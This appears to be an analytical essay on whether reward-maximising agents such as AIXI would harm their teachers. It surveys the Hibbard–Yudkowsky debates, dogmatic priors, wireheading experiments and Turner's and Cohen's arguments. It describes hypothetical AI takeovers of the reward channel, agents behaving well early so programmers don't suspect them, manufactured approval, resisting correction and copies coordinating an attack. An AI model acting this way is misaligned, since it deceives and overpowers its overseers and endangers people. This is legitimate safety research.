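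Good teachers can make sure that helpful behaviour earns the reward *a*, but their kindness or wisdom doesn't improve anything in this inequality. The value of *c* depends on who can run the power stations, and *p* depends on who would win a struggle. For an agent that only maximises reward, lessons about helping people can't take the place of dependence on them unless the teaching changes what the agent is aiming at.

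### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky complained that people defend intuitive theories of AI by appealing to features they haven't described. He said he had tried to explain to Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, why reinforcement alone wouldn't make an AI friendly, and Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had left out temporal credit assignment. This is the task of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

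AIXI was useful to Yudkowsky because its definition is complete, so nobody could defend it in this way. Anyone who thinks a teaching method is safe can ask what AIXI would do if people taught it by that method. Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to accept a "practice loss" if Goertzel's strategy turned out to be fatal with AIXI and Goertzel had failed to notice. He wanted Goertzel to admit that he wasn't yet ready to build something more intelligent than a human, but not to stop work on Novamente.

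The test does refute Hibbard's reply about credit assignment. AIXI traces rewards to actions as well as its hypotheses allow, over its whole horizon. This helps it learn what pleases people, but also helps it find a delayed takeover, in which a hundred unrewarded steps towards the wire could lead to a million rewards.

AIXI's exact definition can also be used to argue that it lacks a supposed weakness. Yudkowsky had claimed that people could easily solve some physical challenges that AIXItl, Hutter's bounded variant, could not. Shane Legg, a researcher who worked with Hutter, guessed that Yudkowsky meant mathematical statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky said he did not, arguing that if people rewarded correct answers, AIXItl would learn how they chose those answers and would probably become far better at it than they were.

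Goertzel replied that he hadn't thought hard about AIXI, and that what he had missed about it was little evidence about Novamente, which his team understood much better. His reply is reasonable, because a teaching method that fails with AIXI might work with a system that learns differently, but he still needed to say which difference would make it work.

He also pointed out that nothing Yudkowsky had written supported even a rough probability of disaster. Yudkowsky accepted that he couldn't formally prove the outcome, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make. His stronger claim, that nobody would get an AI's morality right by accident, rested on a theory he hadn't published. He argued that a good morality contains a piece of information too long to arise by chance. But teachers supply information, so teaching could still work if rewards can convey enough of it.

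### Hibbard's proposal to reward happiness

In 2001 Hibbard proposed building the source of reward into the machine instead of having a teacher give the reward. Developers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic source of reward, which would be positive when people were happy and negative when they weren't. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and Hibbard described the resulting attitude as unconditional love for all humans.

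In a message to the mailing list, Hibbard (2003) still wanted the machine's early teachers to be well-adjusted people whom the public could monitor, screened in the same way as people who control major weapons. He agreed with Yudkowsky that young AIs should have limited senses and limited powers to act. Their first values would be simple measures of happiness, which would grow more complex through learning, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles develop into love for its mother.

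A few days later, Hibbard added that people should stay "in the loop". The AI would get its reward from their happiness, so it would have no motive to design a successor that left them out, and they could use their power over its reward to protect themselves. He thought this was the best hope of preventing the AI's values from drifting, though not an absolute guarantee.

The argument works if human happiness is the only thing that can produce the reward. If a machine can produce the same reward without people, people become an unreliable part of the channel that delivers it, and the designer of a successor would have a motive to replace them.

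### Smiles without happiness

Yudkowsky made this objection in May 2003. If experts trained a machine to recognise happiness in faces and voices, he wrote, it could satisfy its values with a drug or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The design would seem to work as long as the machine couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight if it tried.

Hibbard thought this described a simple machine that responds to immediate signals and lacks a model of the world. He expected an intelligent machine to learn that people are happy in the long run when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. As an example, he said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered a great deal to him, yet he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

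Looking further ahead discourages the agent from using some of the drugs, since a drug that makes people cheerful today and miserable next year would lower the total. But a well-made mannequin can smile for centuries, so if the recogniser accepts it, an agent with a long horizon has even more reason to build one.

The example of Hibbard's wife is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that at least one kind of learner begins with simple signals and comes to care about the person who produces them. If an artificial learner developed in the same way, early teaching by reward might be enough to produce an agent that benefits its teachers. AIXI can't develop this way, because nothing it learns changes what it maximises. Hibbard claimed that any truly intelligent AI would learn as a child does, but he gave no further argument for this.

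Their dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky, in a draft book chapter, used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure. He asked whether a machine hard-wired with such a recogniser would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, arguing that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

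### Telling things apart and sorting them as people would

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky illustrates his answer with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of forests containing camouflaged tanks and 50 of forests without them. The network then correctly sorts 100 new photographs, but when the Pentagon tries it, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forests without tanks on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

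The second batch of photographs had the same flaw as the first, so it only seemed to confirm that the network worked. Similarly, a recogniser of happiness could pass every test its teachers gave it as long as nobody could make a microscopic smiling figure.

Yudkowsky supports the point by counting the ways to sort pictures into two groups. There are 512 possible black-and-white pictures of three by three pixels, so there are $2^{512}$ ways to sort them. If a teacher labels 100 of the pictures, $2^{412}$ of these sortings still fit every label. His own example uses pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which can be sorted in vastly more ways. The learner has to prefer some sortings before it sees any examples, and its preferences might not match its teacher's.

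The count shows that the labels alone don't determine what a learner will learn, but it doesn't show that the learner will probably choose badly. People also learn categories from a limited number of examples, and they mostly agree on the results.

In a June 2006 message, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from grouping them as the teacher intends. An ordinary computer can tell a smiley from a smiling person by checking whether the two pictures are identical, but the training examples don't determine whether both should count as happiness. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard saw the smiley as an obviously stupid choice because Hibbard was comparing it with what he himself wanted.

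Hibbard answered that humans broadly agree about such categories, and that everybody agrees a microscopic smiley is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to follow this consensus if people rewarded it for agreeing with them. Present-day AI systems can readily explain why a picture of a smile isn't a happy person. This supports the first part of his argument, since intelligence does seem to bring knowledge of how people would sort most things.

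In the 2001 design, the reward comes from a fixed recogniser, and the more intelligent machine gets that recogniser's output even when it knows the output is wrong. Suppose the recogniser makes only one mistake in a million on everyday inputs. Someone using it to sort holiday photographs would hardly notice, but an agent rewarded by it has a reason to look for the mistakes, because a single easily made object that the recogniser wrongly accepts could be worth more to the agent than every living person. The agent could understand people better than Hibbard does and still build that object.

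A second problem would remain even if an AI could recognise smiles perfectly. Yudkowsky says that the AI would behave well at first, when it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Later it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The recogniser would correctly classify these as human smiles, but they would no longer be evidence of happiness.

A commenter on *Magical Categories* added that if the AI's reward is proportional to the number of smiles, it has almost no interest in the ones it gets as a child. If its programmers give it 1,000 smiles a day and a factory could make a billion, then over a long horizon the AI would attempt a takeover for any chance of success above one in a million. Its main reason for behaving well in childhood would be to keep the programmers from suspecting anything. An agent with a maximum reward per step, such as the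 cleaning robot, would need far better odds to attempt a takeover.

### One algorithm or every reward maximiser

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm. The tank story concerns an old kind of neural network, which Hibbard had never proposed to use. He saw reinforcement learning as a way of stating a problem that many algorithms could solve. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples, because survival reinforces genes and successful predictions reinforce theories.

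He also asked Yudkowsky to decide whether reinforcement learning could produce intelligence. If it couldn't, it couldn't produce a dangerous machine either. If it could, Yudkowsky had to show why an intelligent machine would be unfriendly, without giving it a recogniser that failed for trivial reasons. Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing about friendliness, although he also doubted that reinforcement learning was enough to produce intelligence.

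The complaint is partly fair to raise against the tank story, because a better learner might have avoided that mistake. It doesn't answer the objection about producing the signs of happiness directly, which concerns what the agent maximises and not how it learns. In an earlier message of the same exchange, Yudkowsky (2006) said he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space in his chapter. AIXI would have been a better example than the tanks. Its predictions are as good as its hypotheses and evidence allow, and it isn't a neural network, so nobody could blame a poor algorithm if it preferred a smile factory to happy people.

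### Letting people correct the definition

By then Hibbard had changed his proposal, replacing the fixed recogniser in 2004 with two learning processes that would keep running together. One would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and be rewarded when people were happy by the first's standards. Hibbard explained in June 2006 that people might one day want to take on other physical forms, so it made sense for the machine to keep learning whom to count as human.

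This lets people correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as the machine counting dolls as happy people. But the first process also determines whose objections count. Suppose 100 people object to its definition of a person, but it also recognises 900 talking dolls as people, and all the dolls endorse the definition. Agreement is then 90%, so the objections don't correct the error. In Yudkowsky's version of this argument, the approval comes from microscopic loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

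The revised proposal therefore needs people to notice and correct an error before the machine can manufacture agreement, whereas the original needed a recogniser that was right from the start. In both designs, people have to keep control of the source of the reward, which becomes harder as the machine becomes more intelligent.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to test an even stronger version. This agent would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how to do so. It would model what made each person happy in the long run and how people affected one another. It would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness and count the dead as maximally unhappy. It would also combine people's happiness using a method, such as averaging, that gave it no reason simply to change the number of people.

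The rule about the dead is needed because the machine could otherwise raise average happiness by killing unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.1, the average is 0.82. If the machine killed the tenth person and no longer counted her, the average would rise to 0.9. If it had to count her as 0, the average would fall to 0.81. Averaging also helps, because a smile factory could then raise the reward only from 0.82 to 1, instead of multiplying it by a million. But the machine would still gain by creating people who were easy to please. Adding ten people with a happiness of 0.9 to the original group, for example, would raise the average to 0.86.

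Yudkowsky dismissed the whole list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He was right that the rules don't answer his objection. They describe what the reward should measure, but the machine would still gain by seizing whatever turned the measurement into reward. He undervalued the list, though, since a machine that followed the rules would treat people much better than one that counted smiles.

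### Hibbard's later change of mind

By 2012 Hibbard had accepted part of this. He cited Ring and Orseau's work on delusion and a related paper by Daniel Dewey as showing problems with agents that maximise a reward sent from the environment. He now preferred to calculate a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, from the agent's own model of the world. A later section explains such designs.

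The agent would still have to learn what to value. Hibbard thought people couldn't write their values down accurately, just as linguists had failed to write rules that captured a whole language, and that machines should instead learn human values statistically from many examples. He also addressed the fear that an AI would kill people for the atoms in their bodies. He argued that every reasonable person gives the worst possible score to a future in which humans are extinct. An accurate model of human values would give it the same score, so an agent guided by that model would stop gathering atoms long before it threatened anyone.

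Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, agreed that a machine able to destroy humanity would also be able to learn human values, but objected that being able to do something doesn't supply a motive to do it. He said that getting the first superintelligent machine to learn and act on people's values would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution, and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

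With this change, the agent's good behavior would no longer depend on its continuing to need people. An agent that really valued a world in which people flourished would have no reason to turn on them once it could manage alone. Its teachers would matter as examples of what people value, rather than because they control its reward. But the designers would need the agent's model to identify real people correctly, and its values to be accurate before it became too powerful to correct.

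### Whose happiness the teachers would reward

An agent could benefit its teachers and still harm everyone else. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that companies and governments would choose the rewards of the largest AIs, whatever individual researchers wanted. Companies would reward profit, and governments would reward political and military power. He wanted a democratic movement to force them to protect everybody's interests, with a public agency to monitor development and enforce the rules.

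Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought such regulations would probably be unworkable, and put more trust in the ability of the best researchers. Hibbard replied that history shows the danger of relying on individuals' good intentions. In 2012 he still worried less about an AI failing to understand human values than about one understanding its wealthy owners' values very well and helping them dominate everyone else.

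The danger that teachers will use the agent against other people is separate from the danger that the agent will take over, and the remedies can conflict. Keeping firm control of the reward button protects a company from its AI but doesn't protect the public from the company. Teaching by reward can benefit people generally only if the teachers keep control and want the general good.

### Rewards from a user's life

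In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, revived the hope that teaching by reward could produce a beneficial agent, in an essay on what they called the era of experience. They expected agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable events in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit might receive a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her reports of how satisfied she was would change how the system combined these measurements. If the reward encouraged something she didn't want, her feedback could correct it before much harm was done.

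This resembles Hibbard's 2004 arrangement, in which one process learns what to reward and another learns how to act. The measurements are harder to fake than a remark, since flattery alone won't lower the user's resting heart rate. But the agent could tell her to attach her step counter to the dog, and she would have to notice the trick to correct it. If ten tricks would raise the reward and she can detect nine, her feedback will remove those nine and leave the tenth as the agent's best plan.

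In the same year, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, objected that the proposal left the central problem unsolved. An agent trained this way could come to want the measurements and the approval themselves, and if it became capable enough, it would have reason to deceive or coerce the user to get them. Feedback can correct an agent only while the user is free to give it and the feedback still reaches the reward function.

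Silver and Sutton's plan is most plausible for agents that make small, visible mistakes and depend on their users for new rewards. The user must be able to recognise harm to herself, including harm that takes years to appear, and change the reward faster than the agent can exploit it. The plan would also work for more powerful agents if training gave them a lasting concern for the user, as Hibbard believed happens with children. Byrnes objects that rewards based on measurements and approval do not guarantee that an agent will develop this concern.

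## How far the conclusions depend on the AIXI ideal

In the arguments so far, AIXI has mostly stood for any very capable reward maximiser. But some of its behaviour comes from details of its definition that a real machine might not share. Four of these details could change what AIXI does to the people who reward it: its prior, the value it gives to its own death, the boundary between it and its environment, and how much it explores.

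### A prior that enforces obedience

The universal prior favours hypotheses with short programs, but a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. This matters little for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI, which will follow almost any policy if given a suitable machine.

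Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. They start with any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "clean the floor and never touch the button". They then add a hypothesis in which the world behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. This hypothesis gets almost all the weight, and the ordinary universal prior keeps only ε/(1 + ε), where ε can be as small as the designer likes.

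While the robot obeys, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so experience never shifts weight from one to the other. If it disobeys, only the ordinary part predicts any reward, at most 1 per step. Disobedience is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step, just under 0.01 if ε is 0.01. A robot that expects 0.9 per step from cleaning will not press the button, even if the ordinary part of its prior assigns probability 1 to the button bringing a reward of 1 forever. It might disobey only if it came to expect less than 0.01 per step from obedience. Leike later proved a version in which every possible environment has a near-copy with the same threat attached.

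A suitable prior could therefore keep AIXI obedient. But the designers would first need a program that behaves well in every situation, and if they had one, they could run it without AIXI. A prior can also lock AIXI into a bad policy just as firmly. One policy in the paper correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, while random guessing would get half of them right, yet AIXI with the matching prior sticks to the policy. Another prior could make AIXI do nothing, or attack its supervisor, as long as it expected some reward from doing so.

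A designer might threaten the robot with endless zeros only for acts on a forbidden list. The same arithmetic would apply to those acts. The threat would also make Michael Cohen's fourth assumption false, that the agent can test where its reward comes from without losing much reward, because leaning a mop on the button would look ruinous. However, the list would have to cover every way of interfering, including persuading someone else to do it. The threat is also untrue, so if the robot ever took a forbidden action at random and then received a press, that press would refute the hypothesis of endless zeros.

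For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct another prior that makes all actions equally good, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. They consider both priors unnatural, but found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A prediction about AIXI must therefore specify the prior, which by itself favours neither side. In practice, though, the conditions for harm are easier to meet, because they require only a prior without a bias against touching the button, and somebody would have to build that bias in.

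### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs in AIXI's sum stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. The robot might give 0.7 to a press and 0.2 to no press, which leaves 0.1 unaccounted for. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the robot's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no further input and so can take no further action.

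AIXI provably values death exactly as it would value a state it could never leave, where the reward was always 0. Nobody has to program this in, because steps that never happen add nothing to the total reward. The earlier comparison between pleasing people and attacking them therefore has the same result whether people destroy a defeated robot or lock it up without reward.

Zero is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best on a scale from −1 to 0. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and earns 0.9 on each by mopping. It could also throw itself down the stairs, which would certainly destroy it before it received another reward. The table shows what happens if its designer subtracts 1 from every reward:

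| Scale of rewards | Mopping for ten steps | Going down the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 0 |
| From −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.1) = −1 | 0 |

If both plans lasted ten steps, the subtraction would lower both totals by 10 and the better plan would stay better. But nothing is subtracted for the steps a robot misses by dying. The robot with positive rewards therefore keeps mopping, while the robot with negative rewards goes down the stairs. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

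Negative rewards would weaken the argument that the agent would harm humans. An agent that had seized its reward could get at most 0 per step, which is no better than death, so it would have no reason to build defences against its own destruction. It would still have a reason to resist people who wanted to capture it and restore the old rewards. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, rather than improve itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk too, because its easiest way to die might be to burn down the house it is in.

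With the usual positive rewards, AIXI tries to preserve itself. The argument that it would harm humans depends on this, but self-preservation also gives AIXI a reason to avoid a fight it might lose.

AIXI also lowers its estimate of a danger the longer it survives. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe house and to a house where each step carries a 1% risk of destruction. After 100 steps, it gives the dangerous house a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps less than 1%. This reasoning is sound, but an agent that survived the dangerous house by luck would reach the same conclusion, and an agent that was destroyed could not correct it. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk on the path it follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk. The result doesn't extend to actions it avoids. If it never jumps off a cliff, it can keep believing that the jump would kill it.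 A robot that had survived many dangerous inspections would therefore see less need to prevent the next one, but it would have learned nothing about the danger of attacking the inspector.

Missing probability can be treated as death, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and the choice can reverse a decision. In one example, a safe action always brings a reward of 1, while a risky action brings 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the ending is death. A cautious agent that treated the ending as ignorance would instead assume the lowest reward possible in that environment, which is 1 per step. It would then choose the risky policy, which would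 be worth 4/3. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, the same caution would make the agent assume −1 forever, so it would no longer seek its own death.

### Damage to its own hardware

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison between AIXI, which stands outside its environment, and a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him, and nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the way he makes decisions.

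AIXI can model its reward wiring, because the wiring is on the environment's side of the boundary. A program can easily describe a world in which cutting a wire stops the rewards or feeding current into it supplies them. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, tested this with a computable approximation of AIXI on grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 tiles. The agent could look for a tile that dispensed ordinary rewards, or step on a blue tile that replaced all its later rewards with a number of about $10^{16}$. It consistently chose the blue tile when it planned far enough ahead, but sometimes missed the opportunity when it had less computing power. It also chose the blue tile in versions where the tile altered the rule for calculating reward or, for an agent rewarded for what it saw, made every place look like a source of reward.

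These runs support the claim that a reward maximiser will take control of its reward when it easily can. They are weak evidence about harder cases, because the agent started out knowing the layout of the grid except for the dispenser's position, and nobody tried to stop it.

The computer that runs the agent is a harder case. AIXI's rule assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step, so none of its plans includes a step where a damaged chip produces a bad one. AIXI can still reach the decision to protect the computer indirectly, because some program describes a world in which the robot's commands have no effect and its reward stays at 0 after a hammer hits a certain box. If that program had enough weight, AIXI would protect the box.

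However, AIXI can't infer this from the fact that the box computes its decisions, because none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of itself. It would have to learn by analogy, perhaps by watching what happened to other robots, because it couldn't learn anything from a hammer blow that destroyed its own box.

This limitation slightly supports the argument that the robot wouldn't harm people, since a robot that doesn't connect the box with its future rewards has less reason to keep people away from it. It also makes the robot more likely to wreck itself by accident. But an agent that understood its own hardware would have a clear motive to guard it, so people shouldn't expect the same protection from a more realistic design.

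An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions with the same programs that predict its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI and show that its beliefs can fail in a trivial environment where the reward equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. Standard AIXI's beliefs converge on this rule whatever actions it takes. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the rule, because it treats its own actions as evidence about which program generates the whole history. Rescaling its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness, but whether this also works for random environments is an open question.

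The result is narrower than the common claim that AIXI would destroy itself by mistake. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. They prefer another variant, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so they are unsure how it would treat improvements to its own code.

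The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also predict their own actions, and can treat those actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of such an agent must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice, and so both cooperate. This might be dangerous for a supervisor with a hundred copies of the same robot. An attack that would be hopeless for one robot might succeed if all of them joined in, and each could treat its own decision to attack as evidence that the others would attack too.

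### An agent that tries everything

A dogmatic prior survives because AIXI explores too little to refute it, and Leike and Hutter point out that adding an exploration component would help. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how dangerous such exploration could be. It studies asymptotically optimal agents, which means that in every computable environment their expected reward eventually approaches the best still available from where they are.

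Such an agent can never permanently give up on anything. Suppose it has pressed an unlabelled switch ten times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives it the maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to press the switch again. The same reasoning applies to the twelfth press, and to any longer course of action that a program could carry out, provided the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000.

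Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success, however small. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call this loss incapacitation.

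The theorem also applies to bystanders, because "the robot burns down the supervisor's house" is an event. If the robot keeps getting opportunities to do it, it eventually will, even if it has no plan to take the button and expects fire to be a bad idea. The house is safe only if the robot first becomes unable to set the fire, perhaps because it has destroyed itself or somebody has locked it up. The theorem doesn't determine whether the fire or the robot's loss of access will come first, or how long it will take. A shorter horizon wouldn't remove the danger, since the proof makes no assumption about how quickly the agent discounts the future.

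The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. If an agent could permanently secure its reward channel, this assumption would be false, so the theorem doesn't cover the takeover at the centre of the case for harm. The theorem instead concerns harm from the agent's experiments. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

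AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never gives any reward. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying the second.

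AIXI won't run a dangerous experiment unless the expected reward justifies it, which supports the argument that it wouldn't harm the humans who reward it. An engineer who added exploration to overcome a bad prior would remove that protection. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a human mentor instead.

### What a real approximation would share with AIXI

An approximation of AIXI that chose actions by predicting their rewards would also treat equal rewards alike, whatever their source. Whether it avoided death could also depend on where the designer set zero on the reward scale. If its training episodes ended when it broke down, with no further reward or penalty, a penalty on every step could teach it to break down early. Bad priors would remain a danger too, since Leike and Hutter stress that their results apply to Bayesian reinforcement learners generally. A practical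 system's prior would come from its design and training data rather than from program lengths, so it might be safer or more dangerous than the universal prior.

A real machine's limited search would still give people some protection. The agents on the grids sometimes missed a single blue tile, and a plan for a successful takeover would be far harder to find.

A physical agent would also lack AIXI's clear boundary between itself and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that are smaller than their environment, are made of the same kinds of parts as it, and have no well-defined input and output channels. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that real agents depend on their environment for resources, and that others can spy on, manipulate and damage them. These weaknesses give people ways to control a machine that they would not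 have over AIXI, such as cutting off its electricity or reading its memory. But a physical agent might also rewrite its own code or tamper with the memory that stores its beliefs. And because it needs electricity to compute, it has a reason to compete for energy even before it controls its reward.

Perhaps the largest difference is that AIXI predicts future reward before every action, whereas a trained system might not. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers of language model agents typically start with a model that can predict, then train it with methods that strengthen whatever behavior worked in the past. The developers generally don't have the model use its predictions to plan for future reward. A system trained this way could earn a great deal of reward without ever aiming at it, and the theorems about AIXI would not show what it was aiming at instead.

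## Whether systems trained by reward pursue reward

AIXI is defined to pursue reward. Developers of a trained system instead use reward to adjust it, and its aims depend on the results of those adjustments. Cohen's first assumption requires a capable agent to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from and use them to get more. If training doesn't produce agents like that, a trained robot would have no interest in its button even if the proximal hypothesis were true.

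### What a reward does during training

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that people had misunderstood what reward does to a learning system. He was writing about policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers commonly use to train language models. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, changes the system's internal numbers θ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

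Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that followed, *b* is the average reward so far, and α sets the size of the step. The action becomes more likely in similar situations if its reward was above the average, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose the cleaning robot is equally likely to use the bin and the rug, its average reward is 0.5, and α is 1. It uses the bin and gets a press. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the probability that it uses the bin next time rises to about 62%. The press affects only the size and direction of the change. The robot may never perceive the press, and the formula doesn't require the robot to predict future presses.

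Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. When the robot puts rubbish in the bin and its supervisor presses the button, the active computations probably concern rubbish, bins and how to move an arm, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening. But by then it cares about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. It therefore has a reason not to press it.

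He thought people develop in much the same way. When someone eats pizza with friends, a reward signal in her brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". Few people devote their lives to producing that signal as directly as possible. Many avoid a drug that would produce it, because taking it would make them stop caring about the people and projects they value. Turner accepted that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and expected that intelligent trained agents might have a similar but secondary interest in reward.

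Developers keep the systems that earn the most reward, but Turner argued that they need not end up with systems that want reward, because this process selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, selection for reaching the goal is also selection for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as they can.

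Turner agreed that AIXI would kill people and seize its reward, but he thought this had no practical relevance because he knew of no real training method whose results approach AIXI. Even if his argument is correct, it doesn't guarantee safety. One of his collaborators pointed out that a robot devoted to tidiness might still take the button from its supervisor to stop her from changing what it cares about.

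### Learning what counts as success

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts that an agent can earn a lot of reward at a narrow task without aiming at reward, as a chess program does if it tries only to win. He denies that this is possible across a wide range of tasks. His player of unfamiliar video games has to learn from its score what counts as success, which is what he means by deliberately optimising reward. He argues that an agent that had found this approach effective in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. He gives only a 10% chance that assumption 1 fails for at least 5% of the very advanced agents that careless developers run.

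His opponents answered that people play new games by starting with ideas about what success looks like and adjusting them to the game. Cohen thinks this describes the same behaviour, since players learn from the score how to adjust them.

In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward". He said the important condition is that the agent treats some observation as evidence about its goal and can interfere with that observation. For example, a chat assistant might treat the words "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success, and it could interfere with what its microphone picks up. Cohen describes an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as one that is certain reward comes from winning. He prefers this description because it shows how certain the agent would have to be.

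Cohen argued in his essay that the agent's deeper reasons don't matter so long as it pursues a high score. Commenters objected that someone learning a new game uses the score to find out what the game is about, but may not want points that she gets by cheating. They added that an agent can use feedback to learn how to reach its goals while keeping the goals themselves fixed. Cohen's argument works for an agent that pursues the score in all circumstances, but not for one that pursues the score it would have received without cheating. The two agents would do equally well in every game where cheating is impossible.

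The video game example gives good reason to think that a competent agent uses its score as evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the agent pursues the score or what the score is evidence of. Cohen would say that the agent can learn what that other thing is only from the score. That may be true of an agent that starts with no goals, but much of the disagreement is about whether any real learner starts that way.

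### People, genes and pretrained models

Cohen argues that people don't learn all their goals from reward signals. If they did, their lack of interest in those signals would be good evidence for Turner. As counterexamples, Cohen offers attraction to others, which people feel before anyone has touched them romantically, and the common fear of snakes. He also suspects that evolution gave people instincts that block shortcuts to pleasure. Someone who is already full could keep chewing food and spitting it out for the taste, but most people find the idea disgusting and pointless. If many human goals come directly from evolution, human behaviour is weak evidence about a machine that gets all its goals from reward.

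Turner and his collaborators had argued that genes can't easily make us fear death. The brain has to learn the concept of death, and its location in the brain isn't known in advance, so genes have no simple way to attach fear to it. Cohen answers that this only makes the task seem hard, since genes evidently do something similar for sexual attraction, even if nobody can say how.

*Two notions of a goal* disagrees about the facts. It argues that humans are born with very few target states, meaning particular outcomes that they are disposed to bring about, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Suckling is one of the few exceptions. The two positions are partly compatible, because a baby might have a small number of innate likes and dislikes and still learn nearly everything an adult wants in detail. Cohen is right to set the human example aside if adults avoid shortcuts to pleasure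 mostly out of innate disgust, but the example supports Turner if they do so mostly because they have learned to care about other things.

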